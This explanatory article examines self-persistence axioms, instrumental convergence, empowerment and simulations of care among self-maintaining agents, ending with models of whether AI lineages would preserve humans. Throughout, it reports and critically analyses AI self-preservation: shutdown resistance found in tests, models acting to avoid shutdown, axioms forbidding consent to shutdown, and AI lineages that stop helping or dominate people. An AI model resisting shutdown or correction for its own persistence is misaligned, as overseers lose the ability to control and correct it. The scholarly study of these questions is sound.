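# Self-persistence axioms, the goals of learned AI agents, and the instrumental convergence argument for self-preservation

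## What a self-persistence axiom says

A self-persistence axiom is a formal requirement that an agent continue to exist or keep its capacity to act. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in whether such a requirement would limit what else a system can want. Some think the limit would be strong enough to make powerful systems safer. For example, the self-published, unreviewed essay *deriving an alignment specification from 5 undeniable axioms* ties a system's persistence to its coherence and its coherence to its capability, and concludes that a supremely capable AI with thoroughly bad goals is structurally impossible. Sceptics answer that nearly every goal already gives a capable system a reason to survive, so the axiom rules out very few goals, and that the systems it does rule out are the ones that would have let people switch them off.

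### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. Freestone, in *There is only one goal or drive*, gives the example of an AI that manages someone's schedule. The program reads invitations and travel times, and its policy determines that it moves the dentist appointment to Thursday and leaves the job interview where it is. If the program scores possible weeks and acts to maximize the score, the scoring rule is its utility function, a numerical ranking of possible futures. An orderly week is then its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Access to the owner's email is an instrumental goal, because the program pursues it only to help organize the week.

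The AI assistants that companies now sell are learned agents, meaning that their behaviour comes from training a model. No designer wrote a scoring rule of that kind into them or otherwise specified their goals, if they have any. *How to Count AIs*, a law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), lists what shapes such a system's goals: its training data, the examples and rewards that shape its values, further rewards for solving problems with checkable answers, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the environment it works in. These ingredients are vague and often conflict, and the article concludes that no human will know the precise goals that result. An axiom about what an agent must want would have to apply to systems like these.

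The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, illustrated it with an artificial mind that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about calculating digits of pi for ever. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, stresses that the thesis requires only that at least one such agent be possible among all possible designs. It need not hold for every architecture or every way of building agents. A persistence axiom could therefore restrict which agents people build without refuting the thesis. The open question is whether the agents that satisfy the axiom have a narrower range of final goals than the agents that do not.

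Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with widely different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Survival is the standard example. A program cannot tidy a calendar after its owner switches it off, so even a program whose only goal is to tidy calendars has a reason to stay on.

### Permanent irrelevance

A careful self-persistence axiom concerns the capacity to act, because a program can exist and be unable to do anything. It requires that the agent never become permanently irrelevant, meaning unable ever again to affect the future. The term "self-persistence axiom" has no standard definition, so this section reconstructs one from the terms used in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), which proposes building machines that have to maintain themselves.

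Suppose the world can be in any of a set of states, and write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that it moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. Christov-Moore and colleagues call a state terminal, or absorbing, if no other state is reachable from it whatever the agent does. For the calendar program that is a little too narrow. Its owner goes on having appointments after the program has gone, so the world keeps changing state; only the program's influence on the changes has ended. A set of states captures this better than a single frozen one. Let D be the largest set such that, for every state s in it:

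- P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, b) for every pair of actions a and b and every s′, so that the choice of action makes no difference to what comes next;
- the probability of moving from s to any state outside D is zero.

An agent is permanently irrelevant when the world is in D.

The definition connects directly with empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can influence the states that follow. The usual form is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's next n actions can carry about the state n steps later:

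Eₙ(s) = max I(a₁, …, aₙ ; sₜ₊ₙ), given that sₜ = s,

where I is mutual information and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions. An agent with four actions that lead for certain to four different states has an empowerment of two bits over one step. If all four lead to the same place, it has none. Inside D empowerment is zero for every n, however far ahead one looks.

In its strict form, the axiom requires a policy under which the probability of ever entering D is zero, a demand no physical system could meet. An agent's hazard is the probability that it is permanently lost in a given period, if it has survived so far. With a constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a day, its chance of lasting 1,000 days is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of lasting ten years is under 3 per cent. It has a chance of lasting for ever only if its hazard keeps falling fast enough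 that the sum over all future periods stays finite. A usable axiom therefore requires the probability of entering D within T periods to stay below a small tolerance δ. Such a rule would control what Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent's health, which is its likelihood of staying clear of terminal states over a given horizon.

A program can be suspended, deleted or ignored without becoming permanently irrelevant. If the owner suspends the calendar program during a two-week holiday, its empowerment over the next hour is zero while she is away, but it will act again when she comes home, so the world is not in D. Deletion is the usual way into D, but a deleted program with a backup may return. The world can also be in D without deletion, for example if the program runs forever on a sealed machine with no output. If the owner merely stops reading the program's suggestions, its empowerment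 is low rather than zero, because it can still send one and she may one day read it.

The axiom is hard to apply when a model is replaced. Say the company that sells the calendar program swaps in a new model and the old one never runs again, but the calendar stays in perfect order. The agent has become permanently irrelevant if it is the old model, but nothing has happened to it if it is the product. The mathematics can't be used to decide which one is the agent, because it assumes that someone has already chosen.

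### Four readings of the axiom

Even with D fixed, people can mean different things by requiring an agent to stay out of it. One is a hard constraint on behaviour. The agent may have any utility function, but no gain, however large, justifies a risk of entering D above δ. This is the cleanest reading, but it creates a problem for agents that must learn about their surroundings by trying things. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) concerns agents whose behaviour is guaranteed to eventually become as good as the best possible in any computable world. Such an agent can never stop experimenting, because if it has tried something only finitely often, there is a conceivable world, matching everything it has seen, in which one more try would bring maximal reward for ever. The paper proves that, unless the agent is already close to the best possible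 reward, every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or stops being regularly accessible to it, with probability 1. A designer who wants the hard constraint must either give up that learning guarantee or tell the agent in advance where the dangers are.

Alternatively, survival can be a term in the utility function, something the agent values and may trade against other things. In a speculative preprint, Tait imagines a conscious AI that ranks self-preservation above all its other goals, as its "Zeroth Goal". The effect of such a term depends on the values given to other outcomes. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities in AIXI's predictions may add up to less than one, and Martin, Everitt and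 Hutter interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. They show that rescaling the rewards can turn the agent from suicidal to dogmatically self-preserving.

Subtracting a constant from every reward can make an agent prefer death, because death brings no further reward and so always counts as zero. An agent that expects 0.2 a step for 100 steps compares 20 with 0 and stays alive. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, it compares −80 with 0 and prefers to die. The subtraction would not affect the choices of an agent that cannot die, because such an agent always collects the same number of rewards, so every option would lose the same amount. Martin and colleagues also found that the agent's confidence in its own survival grows over time, which is a little worrying for any axiom whose tolerance δ relies on the agent's own estimate of the danger.

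On the selection reading, nobody requires systems to persist, but only those that do are still around later, so the survivors tend to have traits that favour persistence. *Artificial Id* (2026) reports an experiment in which controllers received no task objective, and the only pressure on them was that some persisted longer than others. They developed adaptive control of movement, settled on an unintended physical strategy when it prolonged their persistence, and replaced a learned response after its meaning in the environment had changed. None of this requires a wish to survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that scheduled jobs, stored memory and an organisation's dependence on a service can sustain a process even when no single instance of the model runs continuously.

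The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that selection also favours particular goals. Among agents that arise, improve themselves and compete, it expects an advantage for those whose goals involve intelligence and keeping options open. It grants that a brilliant AI devoted to paperclips is logically possible, so it disputes a forecast and not the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possibility. A commenter replied that ants thrive because they fit their surroundings closely, and suggested that swarms of small, fast-changing programs might outcompete clever ones. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, had already distinguished surviving through numbers from surviving through intelligence, and took natural selection to rely on numbers. The distinction is a problem for the essay *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal*, which moves in one step from the AI that survives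 most to the AI that tries to survive, because a lineage can last a very long time without any of its members trying to survive.

The remaining reading makes persistence part of being an agent. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), a system with long-term goals has to track its own operational continuity to fulfil them. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from physics. It defines intelligence over a period as the work a system performs divided by the information it irreversibly processes. A system that degrades its own useful internal structure irreversibly processes more information, which lowers the ratio, so sustained intelligence requires self-maintenance whether or not anyone programmed a survival drive.

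Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, set out conditions that any agent must meet: an observer can tell it apart from its surroundings, it stays the same thing both within a session and across separate sessions, and its descriptions and actions do not contradict one another. They doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions reliably. A language model keeps no record between calls unless someone supplies the earlier text again, and it can give different answers to the same prompt. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) similarly argues that language models rebuild their goals from the latest prompt instead of carrying them forward.

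These conditions give less support to an axiom about motives than they appear to, because they concern whether an observer can identify the same agent at two different times. An old-fashioned chess program easily meets them and does nothing to avoid deletion. If persistence is part of the definition of agency, a system without it is not an agent, but it can still do harm, such as emptying someone's bank account.

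### What has to persist

A person's body, memories and aims normally persist together, so there is no need to specify which of them must continue for the person to survive. In software, they can be separated. Bostrom observed that for programs able to switch bodies and make exact duplicates, the survival of a particular copy may matter little, and that continuity of goals might be a key part of what survival means for them. Arbel and colleagues have examined the problem in most detail, because a legal penalty deters an AI only if it falls on the thing that has the goals. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is always blamed for Betty's misbehavior. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them prospers, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes to keep Betty free, and it is better to treat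 the pair as one agent under the law.

The same question decides what counts as a shutdown. If all running copies of Anthropic's model Claude share one set of goals, the end of a single conversation is no loss to the agent, because other copies continue. If each conversation instead takes its own goals from the user's requests, closing the window ends an agent. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine a model's behaviour), partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this commitment can reassure an agent only if what Anthropic stores shares that agent's goals. Preserving those goals may require memory and context as well as weights. Some goals are also indexical, meaning that they count as achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. A climber who wants to stand on Kilimanjaro doesn't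 achieve that goal when a friend reaches the top, and an assistant that wants to be the one helping the user may not achieve its goal when a copy helps instead.

There is a little evidence on whether current models treat copies as themselves. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems, told models that the machine about to shut down held their only copy and that they would never run again. Shutdown resistance, meaning behaviour that prevents or delays switching an agent off, increased in the models that already showed it. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That interpretation seems too strong, because the added text also made the shutdown sound final, which could give a model more reason to resist whatever it counts as itself.

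Another candidate is a lineage of successors, which is the natural choice for a system that rewrites or replaces itself. Eubanks connects one difficulty with this choice to Turing's halting problem. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will run for ever, so an agent that modifies itself has no general way to check that its next version will last. It is also unclear when one agent ends and another begins as its weights, instructions and memories are replaced, as in the old puzzle of the ship whose crew replaces its planks one by one.

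Arbel and colleagues would avoid these problems by using a legal entity. Their proposed "A-corp" is a company with human owners and AI managers, which holds property, signs contracts and acts only through a secure digital certificate. The company continues even if every AI inside it is replaced, so an axiom that protected the A-corp would not protect any program in it. They expect the managers to guard the company's money and computing power against AIs with other goals, and expect badly run A-corps to run out of both and "die". If they are right, the surviving A-corps would be stable and have coherent goals, but this is still a prediction because nobody has built one.

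### Too loose or too tight

What the axiom forbids depends on what must persist and how much influence is enough. The formal definition counts only the effects of future actions. If the effects of past actions also counted, everything that has ever acted would persist forever and the axiom would exclude nothing, because every act leaves some trace. For example, a program that moved a dentist's appointment changed who sat in the waiting room, and the effects continue after the program is deleted. The formal definition is still loose, because it requires that D have no exit at all. If a copy of the weights sits in an archive and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody will run it again, the deleted program is outside D. An agent could therefore accept every shutdown, stay idle for a thousand years and comply fully.

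Now suppose that the agent is the running instance, and that rescue by other people does not count. Christov-Moore and colleagues lean towards this reading, since they treat terminal states as relative to the agent and exclude recovery through an external reset. Consenting to a final shutdown then leads into D with near certainty, so the axiom forbids it for any reasonable δ. This holds even if the agent has no ambition and no dislike of its operators. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. Taken literally, this version of the axiom would even forbid an assistant from agreeing to end a conversation.

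A designer could choose an intermediate definition, for example by counting an agent as lost once its chance of running again within ten years falls below one half. Whether the agent may accept shutdown then depends on what it expects the operators to do afterwards. It could accept shutdown at a company that it expects to restore it, but would have to refuse at one that it expects to leave the archive untouched.

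## Agents built to maintain themselves: the case that survival needs can lead to care for others

Christov-Moore and colleagues propose giving machines a stake in their own survival. They have in mind robots for eldercare, disaster response and space missions, which will have to keep themselves working in conditions that nobody planned for. They hope that a machine that can break down, and has to work to avoid it, will come to understand other vulnerable beings and look after them. Such a stake could give a machine a reason to resist shutdown, but the researchers argue that a system powerful enough to reshape the world, with no stake in it, may be more dangerous still.

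### From a vulnerable body to a drive to survive

The argument starts from the fact that a physical agent is part of its environment. In a typical simulation, the program that chooses actions is outside the simulated world, so nothing in that world can damage it. A robot's cameras, motors and processor, by contrast, are part of its physical surroundings, and a burst pipe can ruin all of them. Christov-Moore and colleagues call this condition "being-in-the-world", a phrase from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. It comes in degrees, so researchers can build some of it into a simulation, for example by making an agent's eyesight depend on finding a resource or by weakening its motors with use.

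Bodies also wear out. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the universe (roughly, its disorder) never decreases, so keeping anything in order takes a continual supply of energy. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it. Smashing a glass jar, for example, is much harder to reverse than taking off its lid. Death is the extreme case because no reasonable amount of time or energy can undo it. An agent that does nothing therefore drifts towards states from which it can never act again.

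To last, the agent has to counteract the drift, and Christov-Moore and colleagues call the motivation to do so a homeostatic drive. Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps a living body's temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within survivable limits. Earlier versions of the idea include Spinoza's *conatus*, the drive of each thing to persist in its being, and autopoiesis, the biologists Maturana and Varela's term for the way living systems continually regenerate themselves. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, who is also one of Christov-Moore's co-authors, brought homeostasis into the design of "feeling machines".

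There is a gap in this step, because someone else can meet the need for maintenance that a physical body creates. A car also wears out, but regular servicing keeps it running even though it has no drive to maintain itself. The argument is more convincing for a robot on a space mission, far from any mechanic, than for a care home robot with a service contract.

### Persistence as the only final goal

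Some writers make the stronger claim, based on evolution, that every other goal serves persistence. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe a biological agent's terminal goal as self-persistence, meaning surviving long enough to replicate. A bacterium is pursuing instrumental goals when it swims towards food or regulates its acidity.

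Freestone extends the idea to AI and reverses the usual explanation, in which the calendar program stays on in order to manage the calendar. In his account, the program will keep managing the calendar only if that helps it stay on. His example is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Inside the squid, the bacteria get sugar, and their glow hides the squid from predators swimming below. In open water, where glowing would expose them, they stay dark. Their glowing therefore seems to serve their survival.

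Freestone admits that his central claim is a tautology: things that fail to persist tend to disappear. But this doesn't support the conclusion about goals. The calendar program can't do anything unless it exists, but it also can't do anything without electricity, and nobody concludes that electricity is its final goal. Evolution explains why a creature has a trait, but the creature may care about something other than what the trait evolved for. A commenter on the essay gave the example that many people want sex but would rather not have children. The commenter suggested that an AI might likewise come to want to satisfy its developers and be indifferent to the upgrades that follow. Freestone replied that if enough people separated sex from reproduction, humans would start to disappear, but whether a lineage survives doesn't determine what its members want.

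Hamidi and Deacon's version is more careful, because they deny that organisms maximise persistence. An organism has to stay within limits, and it gains nothing in particular by staying further within them. They argue that no single reward can represent this kind of goal. Suppose an animal wants as much food as it can get with at most a 1 per cent risk of being eaten. Ranging widely brings 10 units of food at a 2 per cent risk, and feeding near the burrow brings 3 units at 0.5 per cent, so it feeds near the burrow. Now suppose it tosses a coin each morning and, on tails, stays at home with no food and no risk. Ranging widely on heads averages 5 units at a 1 per cent risk, which is within the limit, and feeding near the burrow on heads averages only 1.5 units, so the animal now prefers to range widely. Mixing the same safe option into both plans has reversed its preference, which can't happen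 to an agent that maximises the expected value of a single reward.

An agent with a survival threshold can stop acquiring resources once it is safe enough. Christov-Moore and colleagues instead recommend that agents maximise their chances of survival, which they can nearly always improve a little by acquiring more.

### Persistence without a survival instinct

*Artificial Id* proposes using persistence to give AI products a sense of direction. Today's AI agents mostly rely on human-written rules for when to start, retry and stop. A small adaptive component (the "id") would instead decide whether to continue, drop or change a course of action, and a language model (the "ego") would work out how to carry it out. So far only the id has been tested, in the experiment on controllers with no task objective in a simulated Petri dish.

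A controller with 20 adjustable numbers steers a body around the dish. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When it runs out, a mutated copy of a living controller takes over the body. The controller never observes its remaining time. The experiment followed 2,048 lineages for 100 lifetimes in each of three runs with different random seeds. In the main test of sensing, the share of time that bodies spent near food rose from about 3 per cent to 68, 74 and 86 per cent in the three runs. A hand-written steering program reached 67 per cent, and the best constant push that ignored the sensors reached 41 per cent. Another test swapped the left and right signals from the food sensor halfway through. Afterwards, populations that had stopped mutating spent less than 1 per cent of their time near food, while those with inherited mutation rates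 recovered to above 41 per cent in all three runs.

None of this is evidence of a survival drive in any individual, as *Artificial Id* acknowledges, because every controller expires and only the body and the population persist. The dish also contained no other agent to care for. The proposal warns that behaviour respecting a constraint can lose out whenever breaking the constraint improves persistence. Kindness that reduces persistence on balance would face the same pressure.

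### Why long survival favours empowerment

A homeostatic drive deals with dangers the agent already knows about, such as a low battery. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent facing unknown dangers over a long period should also keep its options open, and they use empowerment to measure this. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. It is a channel capacity, and the mutual information that it maximises, between an agent's actions A and a later state S, is a difference between two uncertainties:

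I(A ; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state before one knows the action, and H(S | A) is what remains once one knows it. Four equally likely actions with four certain, different results give log₂ 4 − 0 = 2 bits, and a terminal state gives 0. In general, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts it, perfect control over N distinguishable states is worth log₂ N bits.

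Empowerment depends on how many distinct results an agent can produce, rather than how many actions it can take. A robot on an open grid that can step north, south, east or west has 16 possible two-step sequences, but they end on only nine squares, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. In a corner it can reach only six squares, which gives about 2.6 bits. According to *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, the agent's own sensors must also register the results. If a robot can't detect whether its patient is in pain, relieving the pain adds nothing to the robot's empowerment.

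Damage lowers empowerment well before it destroys the robot. Suppose that half the time the robot's motors fail to follow the command and instead move it to one of the four neighbouring squares at random. Each command then has a 62.5 per cent chance of reaching the intended square and a 12.5 per cent chance of reaching each of the others. One-step empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 0.45, a loss of more than three quarters, so an agent that maximises empowerment would have a strong reason to get the motors repaired.

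An agent with high empowerment can still be in danger. A robot at the edge of a cliff, with three safe moves and one fatal one, has 2 bits of empowerment over a single step, because falling counts as a distinct result. In a narrow corridor, where it can safely go left, go right or stay put, it has only 1.6 bits. Looking further ahead helps, because the robot can't reach any new states after a fall, while the safe squares lead to many others. Christov-Moore and colleagues claim only that more empowerment goes with better survival "in expectation", and they stress that maximizing it over short and long horizons leads to different actions.

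### From keeping oneself alive to caring for others

Christov-Moore and colleagues offer two reasons why an agent built to maintain itself might look after others. One is that other agents affect what it can do. If it takes two robots to lift a beam, a robot that lets its partner's battery die can no longer lift the beam. An agent that treats empowerment as zero-sum and restricts others may gain options for a while, but the researchers think this is often a mistake in the long run because it leaves everyone more fragile. They limit the claim to "sufficiently interdependent" settings.

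The other reason is that an agent may come to treat a partner as part of itself. An embodied agent doesn't control even its own body perfectly, so it can't define itself as whatever it controls perfectly. It may instead treat anything that moves predictably and in coordination with it as part of itself. That could include a partner who coordinates well enough, and the agent would then protect the partner's options as its own. Christov-Moore and colleagues call this a "slippery slope" from coordination to care.

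Eldercare, their own example, is a hard case for the arguments from both interdependence and an extended self. A frail patient depends heavily on the robot, but the robot can manage quite well without the patient, so interdependence is weakest where the need for care is greatest. The robot might depend on a fee that stops if the patient dies, but then the contract would be the reason for the care. Whether an AI would need people in general is a separate argument. Extending the robot's self to include the patient doesn't help much either. Someone with dementia who gets up at three in the morning and wanders off is hard to predict and coordinate with, and so is a poor candidate for inclusion. Worse, if being predictable is what qualifies a person for inclusion, the robot could make her qualify by locking her in.

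Christov-Moore and colleagues ran no experiment on this step, and they leave the question of whether maximising empowerment over many time scales leads to care for future work. For now, the claim is only an argument, with some support from other people's simulations.

### Simulations of sharing

The work they consider most relevant to care is Yoshida and Man's *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), which the pair extended in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). Yoshida and Man based their simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy level is either High or Low. A High level has a 10 per cent chance of dropping at each step, and the episode ends if either agent stays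 Low for ten steps in a row. The Possessor's reward at each step is proportional to the fall in its "drive", a measure of how far it is from its preferred state.

A Possessor that regulated only its own energy hardly ever passed food, and the episodes stayed short. Letting it observe the Partner's energy made no real difference. It shared once Yoshida and Man added half of the Partner's drive to its own. Dropping from High to Low raises an agent's drive by 2.94, and a well-fed Possessor that passes food instead of eating has a 10 per cent chance of dropping, so passing food raises its own drive by 0.29 on average. Feeding a Partner that is Low lowers the combined drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47, which more than offsets that increase, but it gives no benefit to a Possessor whose drive doesn't include the Partner's.

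The same pattern held in two larger worlds. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares, and in one version it had to infer the Partner's energy from an outward expression. Over 20 runs per condition, pairs survived an average of about 350 steps when the Possessor only had information about the Partner's state, about 2,150 with coupling alone, and 2,600 to 2,800 with both. An unfed Partner that began at its preferred energy level would starve after 333 steps, so the Possessors without coupling were more or less letting it starve.

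Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the study as evidence that extending the boundary of the self produces care. That is fair, but Yoshida and Man extended the boundary themselves by writing the Partner's drive into the reward, so the extension didn't result from the agents' self-maintenance. Yoshida and Man conclude that care requires some motivation beyond each individual's homeostasis.

The negative result is also weaker than it looks, because these agents had little reason to value staying alive. A Possessor that keeps itself fed expects further rewards of about zero, since its drive is already as low as it can go, and the end of the episode also brings zero. It therefore loses no reward when the Partner dies, even though the death ends the episode for both of them. The agents also discounted rewards by 1 per cent a step, so a reward 1,000 steps away counted for about 0.00004 of its value.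 In the most interdependent world, each agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps and then needed the other's help to move again, so the benefit of keeping a rescuer alive was mostly too distant to matter. The argument is about far-sighted agents that are rewarded for every step they survive, and such an agent might well have fed its partner.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, whose agents seek variety in what they do and in what happens next. Such agents avoid death without any reward for surviving, because death offers no variety. In one test, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a pet. It left the fence open close to 100 per cent of the time when variety in what happens counted as much as variety in its own actions, and about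 half the time when only its own actions counted. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism. However, they made the pet's location part of the agent's own state, and the pet moved at random, so freeing it increased the variety in what happened. The agent would presumably have freed any object that moved at random. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also note that giving a negative weight to variety in what happens would approximate empowerment, since empowerment favours predictable results. They didn't run the pet test that way, but such an agent would seem to have a reason to keep the fence shut.

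*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Polani helped invent empowerment and is another of Christov-Moore's co-authors. The simulation joined two pendulums by an elastic tendon, and each pendulum's controller maximised its own empowerment. When one pendulum was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright, but each generally had less empowerment than in the cases where one dominated. The weaker pendulum did much better when Shah and colleagues programmed the other to maximise the weaker one's empowerment instead of its own. These agents planned only 1.3 seconds ahead and treated each other's actions as noise, so this isn't a test of long-term cooperation either. It does show that maximising empowerment can lead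 one agent to dominate another when their strengths are unequal, which is the situation people worry about with powerful AI.

Even an agent that tries to empower one person may disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found in simulations that an assistant devoted to one user's empowerment could reduce a bystander's. Whether language model agents help each other seems to depend heavily on the setting. *The Energy Society* (2026) put agents built on models of different sizes under survival pressure. They never donated energy in a competitive setting, but in a cooperative one, some smaller agents used so much energy reviving larger ones that they ran out themselves.

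If a designer has to write care into the reward, it isn't obvious why the robot needs a survival drive as well. In the food-sharing world, a Possessor with only the Partner's drive would feed the Partner whenever it was Low. The best reason for including a survival drive comes from the version in which the Possessor had to read the Partner's expressions. It learned to do this by matching its own energy level to the expression it produced. Among Possessors with both coupling and information about the Partner, those that had this training kept the pair alive for more than twice as long as those with an untrained decoder. Having needs of its own helped the agent to recognise need in another. But Yoshida and Man had given both agents the same way of expressing hunger, and a robot with a low battery shows its need differently from a hungry person.

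## Arguments that an AI which must persist would preserve humans

An AI that doesn't care about people could still have a reason to keep them alive if destroying humanity would endanger the AI itself. It might depend on people for its upkeep, never be able to rule out that it does, or be unable to destroy other agents without ceasing to be an agent itself. Several of these arguments come from unreviewed texts, and some of the writers used AI systems to draft the texts or check the proofs. The arguments therefore need careful checking, although none of this makes them wrong.

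Even a sound argument of this kind might show only that the human species would survive, and not that people would have freedom and well-being. For example, an AI could preserve humanity by keeping a few thousand people in a locked compound.

### An AI that needs people

In 1863 Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on "the lower animals". As an argument about persistence, it runs:

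1. The AI must persist.
2. It cannot persist without human help.
3. An AI that must persist will not destroy what it cannot persist without.
4. Therefore the AI will not destroy humanity.

The conclusion follows, and today's AI does need people to staff the power stations, chip factories and data centres. But Butler's comparison gives little reason to expect kind treatment, because people depend on chickens and keep billions of them alive, mostly in inhumane conditions.

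The argument also ignores competition. If a healthy human population benefits every AI, an AI that spends nothing on people gets the benefit for free. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this problem. They don't assume that any AI wants to survive. They ask which lineages grow, where a lineage is a group of AI instances that share a policy, such as the copies of one company's model. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either provides a service to humans, at the cost of a fraction c of its resources, or spends everything on making more copies. Lo and Zhao call the helpful action "aligned", and each lineage has its own fixed share f of instances that take it. With probability p, a cycle brings a shock, such as a failure of shared hardware, that hits the whole lineage at once. The other variables are:

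- m, the number of copies that a self-directed instance funds in a normal cycle;
- hₐ, the number of copies per instance that the lineage can restore by itself after a shock;
- hₕ, the number that humans add if they choose to restore an instance;
- s, the probability that humans help an aligned instance, while a self-directed one gets help with probability 1 − s;
- B, the reward that humans give in a normal cycle, as a fraction of m.

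The average number of copies that each instance leaves is then:

| | Shock (probability p) | Normal cycle (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | s·hₕ + hₐ | m(1 − c + sB) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s)·hₕ + hₐ | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

Humans who can't tell the two kinds of behaviour apart have s = 1/2. The quantity r = 2s − 1 measures how much better than that they do, from 0 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect targeting. Growth compounds, so in the long run the winner is the lineage with the highest expected logarithm of growth. Theorem 1 gives the share f* that achieves this, provided that humans can restore something (hₕ > 0):

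- If s = 1/2, then f* = 0.
- If s > 1/2 and rB ≥ c, then f* = 1.
- If s > 1/2 and rB < c, then f* = p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hₐ/hₕ)/r, with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1.

So selection favours alignment only if humans direct their help towards the AIs that help them. Otherwise, an aligned instance loses something by helping and gains nothing over its competitors. If the extra reward for helping at least makes up for this loss, selection favours complete alignment. If it makes up for only part of the loss, helping people works as insurance, because it slows the lineage down in normal times but leads humans to rescue it after a shock.

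Suppose that shocks come once in 20 cycles (p = 0.05), helping takes a tenth of an instance's resources (c = 0.10), and humans target perfectly but give no rewards in normal times (s = 1, B = 0). The AI can't restore itself (hₐ = 0). The formula then reduces to p/c = 0.5, so half the lineage helps. To see why, let m = 2 and hₕ = 1. A lineage that never helps doubles in every normal cycle and disappears at the first shock. One that always helps grows by a factor of 1.8 in a normal cycle and loses no instances in a shock. One in which half the instances help grows by a factor of 1.9 and loses half its instances in a shock. This last lineage grows fastest in the long run, at about 78 per cent a cycle, compared with 75 per cent for the lineage that always helps.

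Lo and Zhao used ChatGPT and Claude for several derivations, but this case is easy to check by hand. Apart from constants, the lineage maximises p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf), and setting the derivative to zero gives f = p/c. The aligned share is sensitive to human error. It falls to 38 per cent if people help the right instances only 90 per cent of the time, and to zero if they do so less than about 74 per cent of the time.

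### When AI systems can repair themselves

The last term in the formula grows with hₐ/hₕ, the ratio of the AI's own capacity for repair to what people provide. In the worked case, alignment disappears when that ratio reaches about 0.53. If shocks come only once in 50 cycles, alignment disappears at about 0.20, however accurately people target their help. An AI lineage can therefore lose its incentive to help people long before it can manage without them.

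Lo and Zhao describe two ways that selection could stop favoring help to people. First, a lineage may develop its own means of repair. In the worked case, each unit of resources used to help people yields ten units of restoration after a shock (r·hₕ/c). Once the lineage's own repair technology yields more than that, selection switches abruptly to favoring self-reliance. Second, the AI population may grow. A fixed amount of human help is then divided among more instances, so hₕ falls for each one and alignment fades without any new technology.

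People may also stop checking which AIs deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Lo and Zhao treat the willingness to check as an inherited trait and show that selection removes it when the benefits are entirely public. Companies and governments seem more likely to do the checking, however, and they can fund it in other ways. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions are more complicated than their model.

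AI's complete dependence on humans protects them to some extent. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population can't shrink to zero if AI can't restore itself, human help falls to zero as the human population does, and there is a limit on how strongly AI can affect human growth. This holds even when selection favours too little alignment to sustain the human population. As humans decline, they restore fewer AIs, so shocks cut the AI population more deeply and it does less harm to humans. In one simulation, AI grew, humans declined, AI collapsed, humans recovered and AI began to grow again. In such a world, Butler would be right that humans survive but wrong that machines treat them kindly.

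In other simulations, AI could partly restore itself and a larger human population could restore more. The outcome then depended heavily on luck. In only 52 per cent of 1,000 runs with the same starting point and random shocks, the aligned share took no more than ten human generations to reach the level that humans need. The parameters are illustrative, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

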